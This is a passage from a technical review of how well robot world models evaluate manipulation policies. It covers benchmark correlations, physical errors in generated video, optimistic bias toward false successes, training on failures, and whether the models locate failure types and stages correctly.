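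### Ranking policies within one task

WorldFailBench is a much harder test of world models. Zhang and colleagues ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, with 50 trials per policy and task, and ran the same policies in closed loop in seven world models. Three of the policies are versions of π0.5 trained on all, half or a fifth of the same data. The researchers calculated r across the five policies for each task and then averaged it over the tasks, so neither easy tasks nor errors that cancel out in averaging could raise the figure.

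| Evaluator | Average correlation within tasks |
|---|---|
| The simulator, run a second time | 0.942 |
| DW05 | 0.597 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 |
| A2World | 0.043 |
| BWM | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | −0.083 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 |

The first row shows that 50 trials are enough to tell the policies apart, because a second run of the simulator reproduced the first run's success rates almost perfectly. The low figures must therefore come from the world models or from the judging of their videos.

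Some of the differences between models could still be due to chance. If a model's scores were unrelated to the real ones, its correlation across five policies on one task would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 20 independent tasks would then usually fall between −0.22 and 0.22. By this rough standard, four of the seven models did no better than guessing, GE-Sim did slightly better, and only DW05 was clearly useful. DreamDojo did worse than guessing, which suggests that it consistently favours some of the weaker policies. The true range is somewhat wider because the tasks share the same five policies and so aren't fully independent.

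These results don't discredit the high correlations found on real robots. The reference here is a simulator, and a world model that has learned mainly from real video may do badly on rendered scenes. Zhang and colleagues also note that their results apply to complete systems, including the adapters that connect each model to the robot and policies, so a poor adapter could account for a low score. Wang and colleagues showed that high correlations within a task are achievable on a real robot, finding values of at least 0.85 with models trained specifically for the tasks tested.

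Still, a developer choosing between two late checkpoints for a single task faces a situation closer to WorldFailBench's than to RoboArena's, because the policies are similar and there are no other tasks over which errors can average out. A correlation of 0.98 across a leaderboard is weak support for that choice. A correlation measured in closed loop on the same task and robot, with policies about as similar as the two checkpoints, would be better support. Of the real-robot studies, those by Wang and colleagues and by 1X come closest to providing it.

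## Physical errors in the generated trials

A world model gives a policy the wrong score when generated trials end differently from the real ones. Often the robot in the video moves correctly, but an object does something it could not or would not do on a real table. A few kinds of error recur in the examples developers have published.

### Recurring errors

Objects can appear, vanish or change shape. Google DeepMind shows a trial in which an object appears from nowhere during an interaction, and lists contact with small objects as a remaining weakness of its Veo system. Jeon and colleagues found that RoboWorld's scenes are usually stable until the gripper touches an object, which may then disintegrate or change into an unrecognisable shape.

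A model can also treat separate parts of an object as one. One of 1X's tasks requires the robot to pull the tray out of an air fryer. In trials generated after training on a small amount of data, the whole appliance left the counter with the tray. Training on more recordings of the air fryer fixed this, and the model also learned how the base confines the tray's movement. A photograph of a closed air fryer doesn't show where the tray separates from the body, so the model can only learn this from examples.

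In other videos, objects move although nothing is holding them. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated video of a hand putting an object on a plate. The fingers only touch the object, yet it rises with them. A simulated robot that copied the hand's motion failed at the task.

Drift builds up more slowly. 1X's model captures fine details, such as the shaking of the humanoid's neck as it walks, but it gets the position of the lower body slightly wrong. These errors add up with every step, which limits the model's use for long walks through a building.

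### Why arms are easier to predict than objects

The commands nearly determine where the arm will be in the image. The motors usually follow the commands unless something is in the way, and the joint angles, the robot's dimensions and the camera's position determine where the arm appears. The commands don't determine whether a mug will move. That depends on where the fingers touch it, how hard they press, how slippery it is and how much it weighs, and the camera barely shows most of this.

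Take the simplest grasp, with two fingers pressing from opposite sides. If each presses with force N, friction can hold an object of mass m only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². With a force of 5 newtons and a μ of 0.35, friction supports up to 3.5 newtons. That is enough for an empty 200-gram mug (2.0 newtons) but not for the same mug with 300 grams of water in it (4.9 newtons). If the cameras can't see into the mug, both trials start from the same images and could use the same commands, but in one of them the mug slips. The model has to guess, and its guess will reflect whatever usually happened in its training data.

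In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used action replay to measure how accurately models reproduce arms and objects, comparing each generated video with the real episode that supplied its first image and commands. One measure, spatial alignment, matches visual features on the arm and the object between the two videos and calculates how far apart the matched features are. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. IRASim, an older robot world model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm scored higher than the object for every model tested, on both robots and in videos of human hands.

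The measure may exaggerate the gap somewhat because poor feature matches also lower the score, even when a blurred object is in the right place. But a policy acting on these frames would have trouble with a blurred object too.

Current models also differ most in interaction. *WorldOlympiad 2.0*, a benchmark from November 2026, reports a spread of 0.113 in interaction fidelity among three models of two-armed robots, compared with 0.033 in general physical faithfulness. The hardest tasks for these models involved hanging up a cup, which has to stay supported after the gripper lets go.

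### Drift over two minutes

WorldOracle's test episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts at picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water or pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts fail. Duan and colleagues scored each model on the first 30 seconds and on the complete episode. A vision-language model checks the generated frame at the end of each attempt against conditions such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", and the outcome score is the share of conditions it judges to be met. The overall score averages outcomes, spatial alignment and the visual accuracy of the arm and object.

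| Model on AgiBot G2 | Overall, 30 s → full episode | Spatial alignment | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 → 63.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 72.5 → 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 → 26.6 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 53.1 → 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 → 27.1 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 53.3 → 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 → 30.4 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 51.2 → 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 → 35.0 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 55.6 → 42.1 |

The full-episode figures include the good early part, so they understate how bad the later video is. If an episode lasts exactly two minutes and every frame counts equally, spatial alignment over the last 90 seconds would average only about 11 for Cosmos 3 and about 71 for GE-Sim 2.0. Cosmos 3 scored higher overall than IRASim for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds, so a developer who needs long trials can't choose a model from short tests.

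Most published policy evaluations are shorter than these episodes. Google DeepMind's trials last eight seconds and RoboWorld's last 30, so the 30-second scores are closer to current practice. These scores are still rather low, given that Duan and colleagues had first trained the models on 1,779 recordings of the same four tasks. An outcome score of 53 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a video in which nothing happens could satisfy some conditions for a failed attempt, such as the towel still being on the table.

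GE-Sim 2.0 receives the arm's movements as maps aligned with the image, like the pose maps that seemed to help GigaWorld-1. It also had an advantage on this robot because its pretraining included data from the earlier AgiBot G1. On the less familiar YAM arms, its lead over the next-best model in the 30-second test shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Following the arm well didn't guarantee correct outcomes. When the recorded commands came from a policy instead of a human operator, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 79 for spatial alignment and 57 for outcomes, while IRASim scored 52 and 62. The margins of error for the outcome scores overlapped.

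### Whether better-looking video is more useful

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video models on two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin simulator. It averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score, which correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating policy training data, and 0.360 with their usefulness for planning a robot's actions. The drop suggests that the score tracks usefulness less closely than it tracks human ratings, but the usefulness tests covered only six models. With so few models, the 95% interval for the planning correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.91, so that result is compatible with almost any relationship.

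A smaller comparison in the same study is more relevant to policy evaluation. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of the π0.5 policy on between 10% and 100% of the data and ran them in two world models. Both models overestimated success, but Ctrl-World's success rates correlated strongly with the simulator's, and those of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 produced sharper images, with an image-quality score of 0.45 against 0.35, while Ctrl-World reproduced the arm's path more accurately, scoring 0.48 against 0.29. The result gives developers a reason not to choose an evaluator by the sharpness of its frames, though two models can't establish a general rule. Ctrl-World's average correlation within single tasks was also only 0.17 in WorldFailBench, which uses the same simulator.

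*MiraBench* separates physical plausibility from obedience to commands. Its first level checks whether an object keeps its shape, size, colour and material, whether it is still the same object after being out of sight, and whether moving objects accelerate, bounce and settle as physical laws require. The second level checks whether the generated robot completes the task it was told to do, with the right object and sensible motion. (A third level tests for optimistic bias.)

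Across 12 model configurations, scores for keeping objects consistent ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100, while scores for obeying physical laws ranged only from 7.0 to 25.5. The commercial video generator Kling 3.0 Omni scored 100 for both hidden objects and task completion but 14.6 for physical laws. Errors in tracking moving objects also lower the physical-laws score, so how bad 14.6 is depends on what real footage would score. Kling's perfect completion score is weak evidence that it could evaluate policies, because it follows a text instruction and can generate any arm motion that completes the task.

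Larger models were not reliably better at following actions. Increasing DreamDojo from 2 to 14 billion parameters raised its object-consistency score from 21 to 39, but its task completion only from 14% to 18%. Further training the 2-billion-parameter model on data from the GR-1 humanoid raised its task completion from 14% to 92%. Like 1X's experience with the air fryer, this suggests that recordings of the relevant robot and task help a developer more than a bigger model does.

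Jiang and colleagues use a model to generate a video from an image and an instruction, then extract the robot motion it implies and execute that motion in a physics simulation of the same scene. For videos of human hands, they track the fingers and convert their positions into gripper poses. For videos of robots, a separate network infers the joint movements from successive frames. If the video shows a workable way to do the task, the simulated robot should succeed.

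The simulation also checks each step, which shows where the motion fails. In Wan 2.6's videos of a hand putting an object on a plate, the extracted motion reached the object every time, lifted it 75% of the time and placed it 70% of the time. Most of the failures came between touching and lifting, where grip matters. Robot videos did worse; on the same task, motion from Veo 3.1's videos made contact in 40% of episodes and lifted the object in 10%. Training the Cosmos model on 50 recordings per task raised its success rates across the eight robot tasks from 0–10% to 20–90%, though each figure comes from only ten episodes.

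Faulty extraction probably explains only a small part of these failures. When Jiang and colleagues applied the same procedure to real videos of successful attempts, the simulated robot succeeded 97.1% of the time when the videos showed hands and 95.7% when they showed robot arms. Extraction may be less accurate on generated video, where robot arms are often distorted. The test also involves models that follow text, so it is stronger evidence that video models get contact wrong than of how well any of them would evaluate a policy.

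Many of these benchmarks depend on simulators, and their results may not carry over to real robots. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Shang and colleagues (2026) used world models to plan actions and generate training data on two simulators and a real two-armed robot. The models' success rates on the two simulators were positively correlated, but the correlation between simulated and real tasks was much weaker.

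### Adding touch and task outcomes

If cameras can't show grip and slip, the model can also predict what touch sensors would measure. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot whose fingertip sensors photograph how a soft surface deforms on contact. Their model arranges the camera views, the touch images and a map of the surface's deformation in one large picture, and predicts it all at once. In one example, when they forced the gripper open mid-trial, the generated block fell and the contact pattern disappeared from the touch images.

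The picture also contains a patch whose texture indicates whether the task is complete. During further training, a separate classifier estimates from each generated camera frame whether the task has succeeded. The model is penalised when this estimate differs from the classifier's estimate for the real frame from the same moment, whether the generated frame shows a false success or a false failure.

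Xing and colleagues tested how supervising the task outcome affects policy evaluation, using three kinds of policy and four tasks: placing a test tube, unscrewing a bottle cap, moving blocks and turning a Rubik's Cube. They ran the policies in closed loop and compared success rates over three batches of 20 scenes per policy and task. The supervision raised the average within-task correlation with real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885. The gains were largest for the test tube and blocks, and minimal for the Rubik's Cube, where the correlation was already high. Some measures of image quality got worse. LPIPS error, for instance, rose from 0.097 to 0.132.

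This improvement came from outcome supervision. Both versions of the model predicted touch, so the comparison doesn't show how much touch contributes. The correlations may also be easier to achieve than they look, because the nine points for each task come from only three policies of very different strength. In a separate set of real trials, one of these policies never succeeded on two of the tasks. The classifier also needs real recordings of each task, so this remedy suits a team that tests the same few tasks repeatedly.

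WorldArena 2.0 contains more direct tests of touch, although its models plan the robot's actions instead of evaluating a policy. Jin and colleagues added touch prediction to three video models and tried them on two simulated tasks. Wan 2.2 predicted the touch images best and inserted an HDMI plug every time, while ACT, an ordinary policy with touch input, succeeded 20% of the time. All three video models failed every time at lifting a bottle, while ACT succeeded 80% of the time. Jin and colleagues attribute the video models' failures to the need to control force continuously over a long movement. They also conclude that better touch prediction leads to better fine manipulation, but the evidence is weak because the other two models had similarly poor touch predictions, yet one inserted the plug 70% of the time and the other never did.

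### When an error changes the verdict

A visible error in a generated video doesn't always change the judged outcome. In one WorldOracle example, the arm and towel followed the wrong path and the video scored 9.7 for spatial alignment, but the gripper ended up holding the yellow towel, as it did in reality. In another, the arm's path was accurate enough for the video to score 80.8, but a green drawer was left open when the real robot had closed every drawer. A judge that checks only the outcome would be right about the towel trial and wrong about the drawer trial.

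Whether an error changes the verdict also depends on the task's tolerance. An object generated two centimetres out of place will still land in a wide bowl, but a peg with the same error will miss its hole. An error in the background, or in a trial that was going to fail anyway, usually doesn't change the verdict. In closed loop, an error can also matter because the policy reacts to it. For example, if a mug dissolves, the policy may have nothing to reach for.

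The effect of a physical error on a policy's score also depends on the scoring rule. On Jeon and colleagues' progress scale, a trial in which the object disintegrates after contact gets a 3, between 2 for approaching without contact and 4 for nearly succeeding.

Physical errors can leave the ranking of policies unchanged if they are about equally common for every policy. But most of these errors occur during contact, and a good policy may handle objects more often, perhaps because it adjusts its grip before lifting. Its trials then have more chances to go wrong. If errors turn 50% of the successes of a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time into failures, but only 30% of the successes of a 60% policy, the better policy scores 40% and the weaker one 42%. Developers can check for this by counting how often objects break up or vanish in each policy's trials before comparing scores.

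## False successes and optimistic scores

When a generated mug dissolves in the gripper, a trial that would succeed on the real robot can count as a failure. World models also make the opposite error. The gripper misses the mug, and in the video the mug rises with it anyway. This tendency to show success after actions that fail in reality is called optimistic bias, and *MiraBench* defines it as a conditional probability. Take a starting image, a task and a sequence of actions that fails in reality, and let Y be 1 if a video shows the task completed and 0 if it doesn't. Then

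OB = P(Y = 1 in the generated video | Y = 0 in reality),

averaged over scenes, tasks and kinds of failure. Failure preservation is 1 − OB, the share of failing action sequences that the model also shows as failing.

The definition holds the actions fixed, so it applies to action replay. In closed-loop trials, a developer instead sees an optimistic score, meaning a predicted success rate above the real one. A model can have a strong optimistic bias and still give scores that are too low if it also predicts failure in many trials that should succeed.

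### Why the scene can outweigh the action

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because the people who collect them usually discard failures or never record them. In such data, an image of a gripper approaching a mug is nearly always followed by images of the mug in the air. A network can therefore predict the ending quite well from the first image, and training gives it little reason to learn how the ending depends on a small change in the gripper's position. *MiraBench* expresses this as a product of two factors:

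p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a),

where v is the generated video, o the starting image and a the actions. The first factor is the scene prior, which covers what usually happens in scenes like this one. The second is the action residual, which covers whatever difference the particular actions make.

Suppose 95% of the training episodes that begin with a certain scene end in success, so the prior odds of success are 19 to 1. The robot closes its gripper slightly too early, and the model has learned that this motion is five times as common in failed episodes as in successful ones. The odds of success fall to 19 to 5, so the model still shows a success 79% of the time. For failure to become the likelier outcome, the model would have to learn that the motion is more than 19 times as common in failed episodes, and a model trained on few failures will rarely learn such a strong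 association.

The arm's motion is easier to predict from its commands than the object's, so in the generated video the arm follows the commands while the object does what objects in the training data usually did. For example, when 1X trained its world model without examples of failures, objects shifted into positions that made them easier to pick up, the gripper could grasp things that were too far away, and obstacles got in the way less than they should have.

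### Actions altered to fail

*MiraBench* tests the idea by changing the actions while keeping the scene the same. It starts from successful episodes with the GR-1 humanoid and a two-armed robot and alters the actions in one of six ways: too little grip force, releasing too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, unsteady contact, tilting the wrist, or overshooting the object. Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a description of the same mistake. A vision-language model then judges seven frames from late in the video, and the majority verdict decides the result.

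| Model | Input | Normal tasks completed (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, post-trained on GR-1 | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo 14B, post-trained on GR-1 | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos 2B, post-trained on GR-1 | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos 14B, post-trained on GR-1 | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
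| Cosmos 14B, post-trained on GR-1 | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Post-training the smaller DreamDojo model on successful GR-1 recordings made it far better at showing normal tasks but halved its failure preservation. A developer who checked only the normal-task results would think the model had improved overall. The factorisation predicts this pattern, because more successful recordings strengthen the scene prior without teaching the model what a failing action does.

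The larger DreamDojo models preserved only 12.8% of failures, so size didn't help either, though it is less clear whether it hurt. Nearly all of the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. If so, the drop from 48.7% to 23.1% is probably real, but the gap between 23.1% and 12.8% for the two post-trained models could easily be chance.

Text models mostly scored higher, but their test was easier. An instruction that describes the cup slipping out of the hand nearly states the outcome, whereas a model given motor commands has to predict the outcome from them. Wan 2.1's 87.2% is therefore weak evidence that it could evaluate a policy.

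There are two reasons to doubt that these numbers are rates of false success. First, the untuned 14B model completes only 18% of normal tasks, yet on this reading its failure preservation of 12.8% would mean it shows success in 87% of trials that should fail. The two figures probably don't measure success in the same sense. Second, *MiraBench* treats a model as biased when the video for the altered actions still matches the successful baseline, so the score probably reflects, in part, whether the video changes at all when the actions do.

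The benchmark also assumes that every altered action would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a study of the same bias, replayed altered demonstrations to check their outcomes, and 580 still succeeded. A robot that tilts its wrist slightly may still put the cup on the shelf, and a model that correctly shows this would lose points. The table is good evidence that these models respond too little to actions, but it probably overstates how often they would turn an ordinary policy's failure into a success.

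A test on real policy behaviour gives a much lower figure. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ran four VLAs on three two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and replayed the actions from all 240 trials in two world models. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether it showed success. Of the 144 trials that failed in the simulator, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes, an optimistic bias of 18%. One likely reason for the difference is that a policy often moves differently after a miss, while an altered demonstration carries on as if the robot were holding the object.

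### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Published results show that world models can underrate policies as well as overrate them. When Bardhan and colleagues scored policies by the number of task stages completed, both Ctrl-World and their improved version of it made the tasks easier than they really were. Google DeepMind's Veo system, by contrast, predicted success rates below the real ones.

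Quevedo and colleagues got both results from one world model. They ran OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator and in the world model, which had been trained partly on OpenVLA's rollouts in that simulator. Then they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, making them unlike anything in the training data.

| Policy and tasks | Success in the simulator (%) | Success in the world model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91 | 69 |
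| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72 | 56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47 | 16 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.1, all tasks | 9 | 50 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.2, all tasks | 6 | 28 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.5, all tasks | 0 | 12 |

The world model underrated the familiar policy on every group of tasks and overrated all three noisy versions.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let p be a policy's real success rate, b the optimistic bias, and t the share of real successes that the model also shows as successes. The predicted rate is

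q = tp + b(1 − p),

which has the same form as the equation for a judge's errors. The score is too high when p is below b/(b + 1 − t) and too low when p is above it. In the DreamTrue test, Ctrl-World showed 83 of the 96 real successes correctly, so t is 86% and the crossover is at about 57%. With those error rates, it would score a 20% policy at 32% and a 90% policy at 80%. Two studies could therefore report opposite errors for the same world model just because they tested policies of different strength.

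But this can't explain all of the LIBERO results. The slightly noisy policy really succeeds 9% of the time, so even if the model scored all of those runs as successes, at least 41 of the 50 points must come from false successes. That requires a bias of 45% or more. On the long tasks, the model gave the clean policy a score of only 16%, which limits the bias there to 30%. The standard errors are 10 to 15 points, so the contrast isn't certain, but it looks as if the model's bias was stronger for unfamiliar actions. This would make sense if unfamiliar actions give the model little information, so that its predictions depend more on the scene.

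Other differences between the studies push scores down. Long trials give objects more time to blur or vanish, which is consistent with the world model keeping about three quarters of OpenVLA's success rate on the spatial tasks but only a third on the long ones. A strict judge also lowers scores, and a policy may act worse on generated images than on real ones. A world model that has seen many failures in training should also have a weaker prior towards success. Google DeepMind's result doesn't show which of these factors was responsible, and a low average score could still include a fair number of false successes alongside trials spoiled by generation errors.

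### When the ranking survives

If t and b are the same for every policy, the predicted rate is b + (t − b)p. This rises with p when t is greater than b, so the policies are ranked correctly however optimistic the model is. The gaps between policies are multiplied by t − b, so they shrink, as they do with judge errors. The order can change if b differs between policies. In the made-up example below, the model shows 90% of real successes correctly for all three policies.

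| | Real success rate | Score if the bias is 30% for all | Bias, if it varies | Score if the bias varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 78% | 10% | 74% |
| Policy B | 60% | 66% | 30% | 66% |
| Policy C | 40% | 54% | 70% | 78% |

If the bias is the same for all three policies, the gap between A and C shrinks from 40 points to 24, but a developer would still choose A. The developer would choose C, the worst policy, when the bias varies between policies.

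When two policies have similar real success rates, a smaller difference in bias, the share of failures scored as successes, can reverse their ranking. If the evaluator recognizes 90% of real successes, a policy that really succeeds 70% of the time with a bias of 20% scores 69%. A policy that really succeeds 60% of the time scores higher if its bias exceeds 37.5%.

Bardhan and colleagues' results are closer to the harmless case. Their improved model still overrated the policies, but its mean maximum rank violation was 0.006, compared with 0.053 for the original Ctrl-World. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they tested only three policies, with five real trials per policy on each task.

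The LIBERO results look more like the harmful case. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the clean policy succeeds 67% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the world model. The version with the least added noise succeeds 9% of the time in the simulator and 50% in the world model. Quevedo and colleagues claim only that the world model preserves the ranking among the noisy policies and among the groups of tasks, which it does. But it ranks this noisy policy above the clean one. The 8-point lead is well within the margin of error, but a developer still couldn't tell from these scores that the clean policy is far better.

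False successes are most worrying when the candidate policies differ in how closely their behavior resembles the world model's training data. An early checkpoint may move less like the demonstrations than a finished one, and a policy with a new design may move unlike either. One check is to replay each policy's failed real trials in the world model and count how many it scores as successes. Thirty failures per policy would be enough to estimate the false-success rate to within about 18 percentage points and to notice a difference like the one between A and C.

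### Training on real failures

A natural remedy is to include failures in the world model's training data. 1X found that recordings of its own policies acting autonomously improved the model's predictions most, and that the failures among them were critical. Failures that human operators staged didn't help the model recognise the difficult failures of real policies, because they had obvious biases. 1X gives no figures for this comparison, but the explanation is plausible. A person asked to fail may miss a mug by a wide margin, and a model can learn to recognise that motion without learning what happens when a gripper is a few millimetres off. Autonomous failures also resemble the trials that the model will later evaluate.

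Training only on added failures, though, can make a model predict failure too often. A model that shows every trial failing has no optimistic bias but is useless as an evaluator. A remedy has to lower b without lowering t by a similar amount. In *World Models Dream of Success*, training on fresh failures from a policy cut optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that succeed, so part of the apparent improvement was general pessimism.

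The same study tried labelling every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training data fell again, but on new cases the model's values for successful and failing actions differed by only 0.103. The difference was 0.282 with the study's method, CureWM, which uses the verified outcome of each altered action. The study has hardware evidence for two objects on one robot and doesn't test whether the repaired models rank policies better.

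This is consistent with 1X's advice. In its experiments on the amount of data, 1X balanced every training set between successes and failures, so the model had to learn what distinguishes them.

### Training on failures nobody recorded

Collecting and labelling failures takes robot time and human work. Two groups instead alter the actions in existing demonstrations and have the world model generate the outcomes. They have no real video of these outcomes to train the model on, so they score several generated versions of each and use reinforcement learning to favour the better ones.

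Tu and colleagues do this for HF-WM, the model whose replayed success rates closely matched those of real RoboArena policies. They choose clips in which the gripper opens or closes and alter the actions in half of them, for example by reopening the gripper after a grasp, preventing a release, or shifting the arm. One reward measures whether the arm in the video follows the altered actions. The other comes from a vision-language model, which answers eight yes-or-no questions about physical plausibility, such as whether an object floats without support. Dropping the object doesn't lower this reward if the fall is believable.

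Both rewards were necessary. With the plausibility reward alone, the model tended to produce nearly static scenes or motion that ignored the commands, because a scene in which nothing happens breaks no physical law.

Tu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 100 successful and 100 failed real trajectories. A separate network inferred the robot's actions from each generated video, and they measured the error between these and the actual commands. On the failed trajectories, training with altered actions reduced the error from 0.376 to 0.336, while the same reinforcement learning without them reduced it only to 0.374. On the successful trajectories, both versions reached 0.328, so the altered actions helped specifically with failures. Image quality on failures also improved slightly. In one example, a cup that used to hang in the air after the gripper reopened now falls.

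These measures don't give a rate of false successes. A video can reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still show the wrong thing happening to the cup, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the scores are less optimistic.

DreamTrue uses a similar approach with a different reward. Li and colleagues keep the starting images the same but shift the endpoint of the arm's motion, so that the arm may miss the object. They score the generated videos with a vision-language model, which they trained on 31,600 clips to detect defects in the robot, the objects and the interaction between them. An object that rises after a missed grasp is an interaction defect, and a judge can detect it without information about the real outcome. For unaltered actions, the world model also gets a reward for matching the recorded video, which should make it less likely to show failure every time.

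Three people checked the model's videos for 160 sets of altered actions. Post-training cut the share of videos with interaction defects from 48.1% to 6.3%, while the arm followed the commands about as well as before. GE-Sim 2.0 had a defect rate of 7.5% on the same test, too close to 6.3% to show a difference between the two models. The reward model scores only what is visible, so a grasp hidden behind the gripper could still be wrong without being penalised.

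In the replay of the 240 RoboTwin trials, DreamTrue showed 12 of the 144 failures as successes, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points across the combinations of policy, task and setting, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World. It also correctly showed 85 of the 96 successes, compared with 83 for Ctrl-World, so it didn't reduce false successes by showing more of the actual successes as failures.

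It is unclear how much of this is due to the altered actions, because the comparison is between two different models, not one model before and after post-training. DreamTrue was also trained on RoboTwin recordings, while Ctrl-World was developed on DROID, so training on data from the simulator may have contributed.

DreamTrue's overall success rate was only 0.4 points too high, partly because of the mix of trials. Its 12 false successes nearly offset its 11 false failures because 40% of the trials really succeeded, close to the rate of about 42% at which the two kinds of error would cancel out. With the same error rates, a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time would score about 72%.

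## Whether the model shows how, where and when a policy fails

A world model can predict a success rate almost exactly, as DreamTrue did in the RoboTwin test, and still show the wrong kind of failure. For instance, the video might show the robot dropping a cup that the real gripper never reached. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know what to fix, though hardly to one who wants only a score.

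Zhang and colleagues built WorldFailBench, published in October 2026, to measure such mismatches. The benchmark includes the 20 RoboTwin tasks used in its success-rate comparison, ten simulated LIBERO tasks with three policies, and two tasks for a real Unitree G1 humanoid with four policies each. With 50 trials per policy on each task, it has 6,900 reference trials. They tested all seven world models on RoboTwin and all but BWM on LIBERO and the G1, after training each model further on expert data from the relevant platform.

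A policy can fail differently from one run to the next, even in a simulator. The baseline here is therefore again a rerun of the simulator, which shows how much the failures vary by chance.

### Planning failures and execution failures

Two experts classified each failed trial as a planning failure or an execution failure. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong target or step, or does the steps in the wrong order, for example closing a cabinet before putting the object inside. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but performs it badly, for example closing the gripper beside a mug's handle. The experts agreed on 92% of the labels, and a third expert settled the rest. The labels describe visible behaviour, so an "execution failure" could still result from the policy misinterpreting the image.

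For each task and policy, let p be the share of all trials, including successes, that end in a planning failure, and e the share that end in an execution failure. The type frequency error is

½ × (|p_ref − p_wm| + |e_ref − e_wm|),

where "ref" stands for the reference environment and "wm" for the world model. Suppose a policy has 10% planning failures and 30% execution failures in the simulator, and the world model shows 30% and 10%. Both success rates are 60%, but the type frequency error is 20 points.

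On RoboTwin, the average error ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the rerun. A world model that shows too many failures also gets a high error, so these figures don't measure only wrong diagnoses. If it showed 25% planning failures and 55% execution failures in the example above, the error would again be 20 points, although it would correctly show that execution is the bigger problem. When every failure has a type, the error is at least half the error in the success rate.

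The benchmark also uses correlations to measure whether a world model shows which policies are more prone to each type of failure. DW05, the model that ranked policies best, had a correlation of 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. A2World had 0.353 for planning failures but −0.086 for execution failures, so it gave some indication of which policies choose badly but not of which policies handle objects badly.

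### The stage at which the policy fails

Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and the experts marked the earliest event that prevented success. The stage frequency error is the sum, over all stages, of the differences in failure frequency between the reference and the world model. It can reach 200 points, because a failure that occurs at one stage in the reference and another in the world model counts at both.

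| Evaluator on RoboTwin | Type frequency error (points) | Type correlation | Stage frequency error (points) | Stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator, run a second time | 6.1 | 0.814 | 9.4 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.402 | 65.5 | 0.052 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.191 | 63.3 | 0.095 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 0.239 | 72.1 | −0.004 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.134 | 78.3 | −0.061 |
| DreamDojo | 22.4 | −0.102 | 66.7 | −0.123 |
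| BWM | 23.6 | 0.011 | 75.1 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 33.5 | 0.023 | 81.7 | −0.046 |

DW05's correlation was 0.597 for success rates but only 0.052 for stages, and the other models' stage correlations were also close to zero. The rerun's stage correlation was 0.903, so random variation between trials can't explain the models' low figures.

In one task, where the robot arranges three blocks by size, the failures shift between stages. The figures below are the percentages of all FastWAM policy trials that failed at each stage.

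| | Reaching | Grasping the small block | Placing | Other stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 2 | 66 | 16 | 4 | 88 |
| DreamDojo | 12 | 6 | 46 | 12 | 76 |
| BWM | 18 | 66 | 10 | 6 | 100 |

In the simulator, the policy usually fails to grasp the small block. In DreamDojo's videos, it nearly always grasps that block but then often fails to place a block. The failures shifted from grasping to placing in this way for all five policies. BWM located the failures correctly, even though its success rates were almost useless for ranking policies across the benchmark.

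DreamDojo's main error is at the grasp, and placing isn't much harder there than in the simulator. In the simulator, 32% of trials get past the first grasp, and half of those fail at placing. In DreamDojo, 82% get past it, and 56% of those fail at placing. This comparison is approximate because the labels don't distinguish between placing the first, second and third block. If the block rises after a grasp that should have missed, the trial continues and can fail later, so a false success early in a task can look like a weakness in a later skill.

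A developer who trusted these videos would work on fixing placing failures. Eliminating them all would raise the success rate in the simulator from 12% to at most 28%, but DreamDojo would predict a rise from 24% to as much as 70%.

### Small changes that turn success into failure

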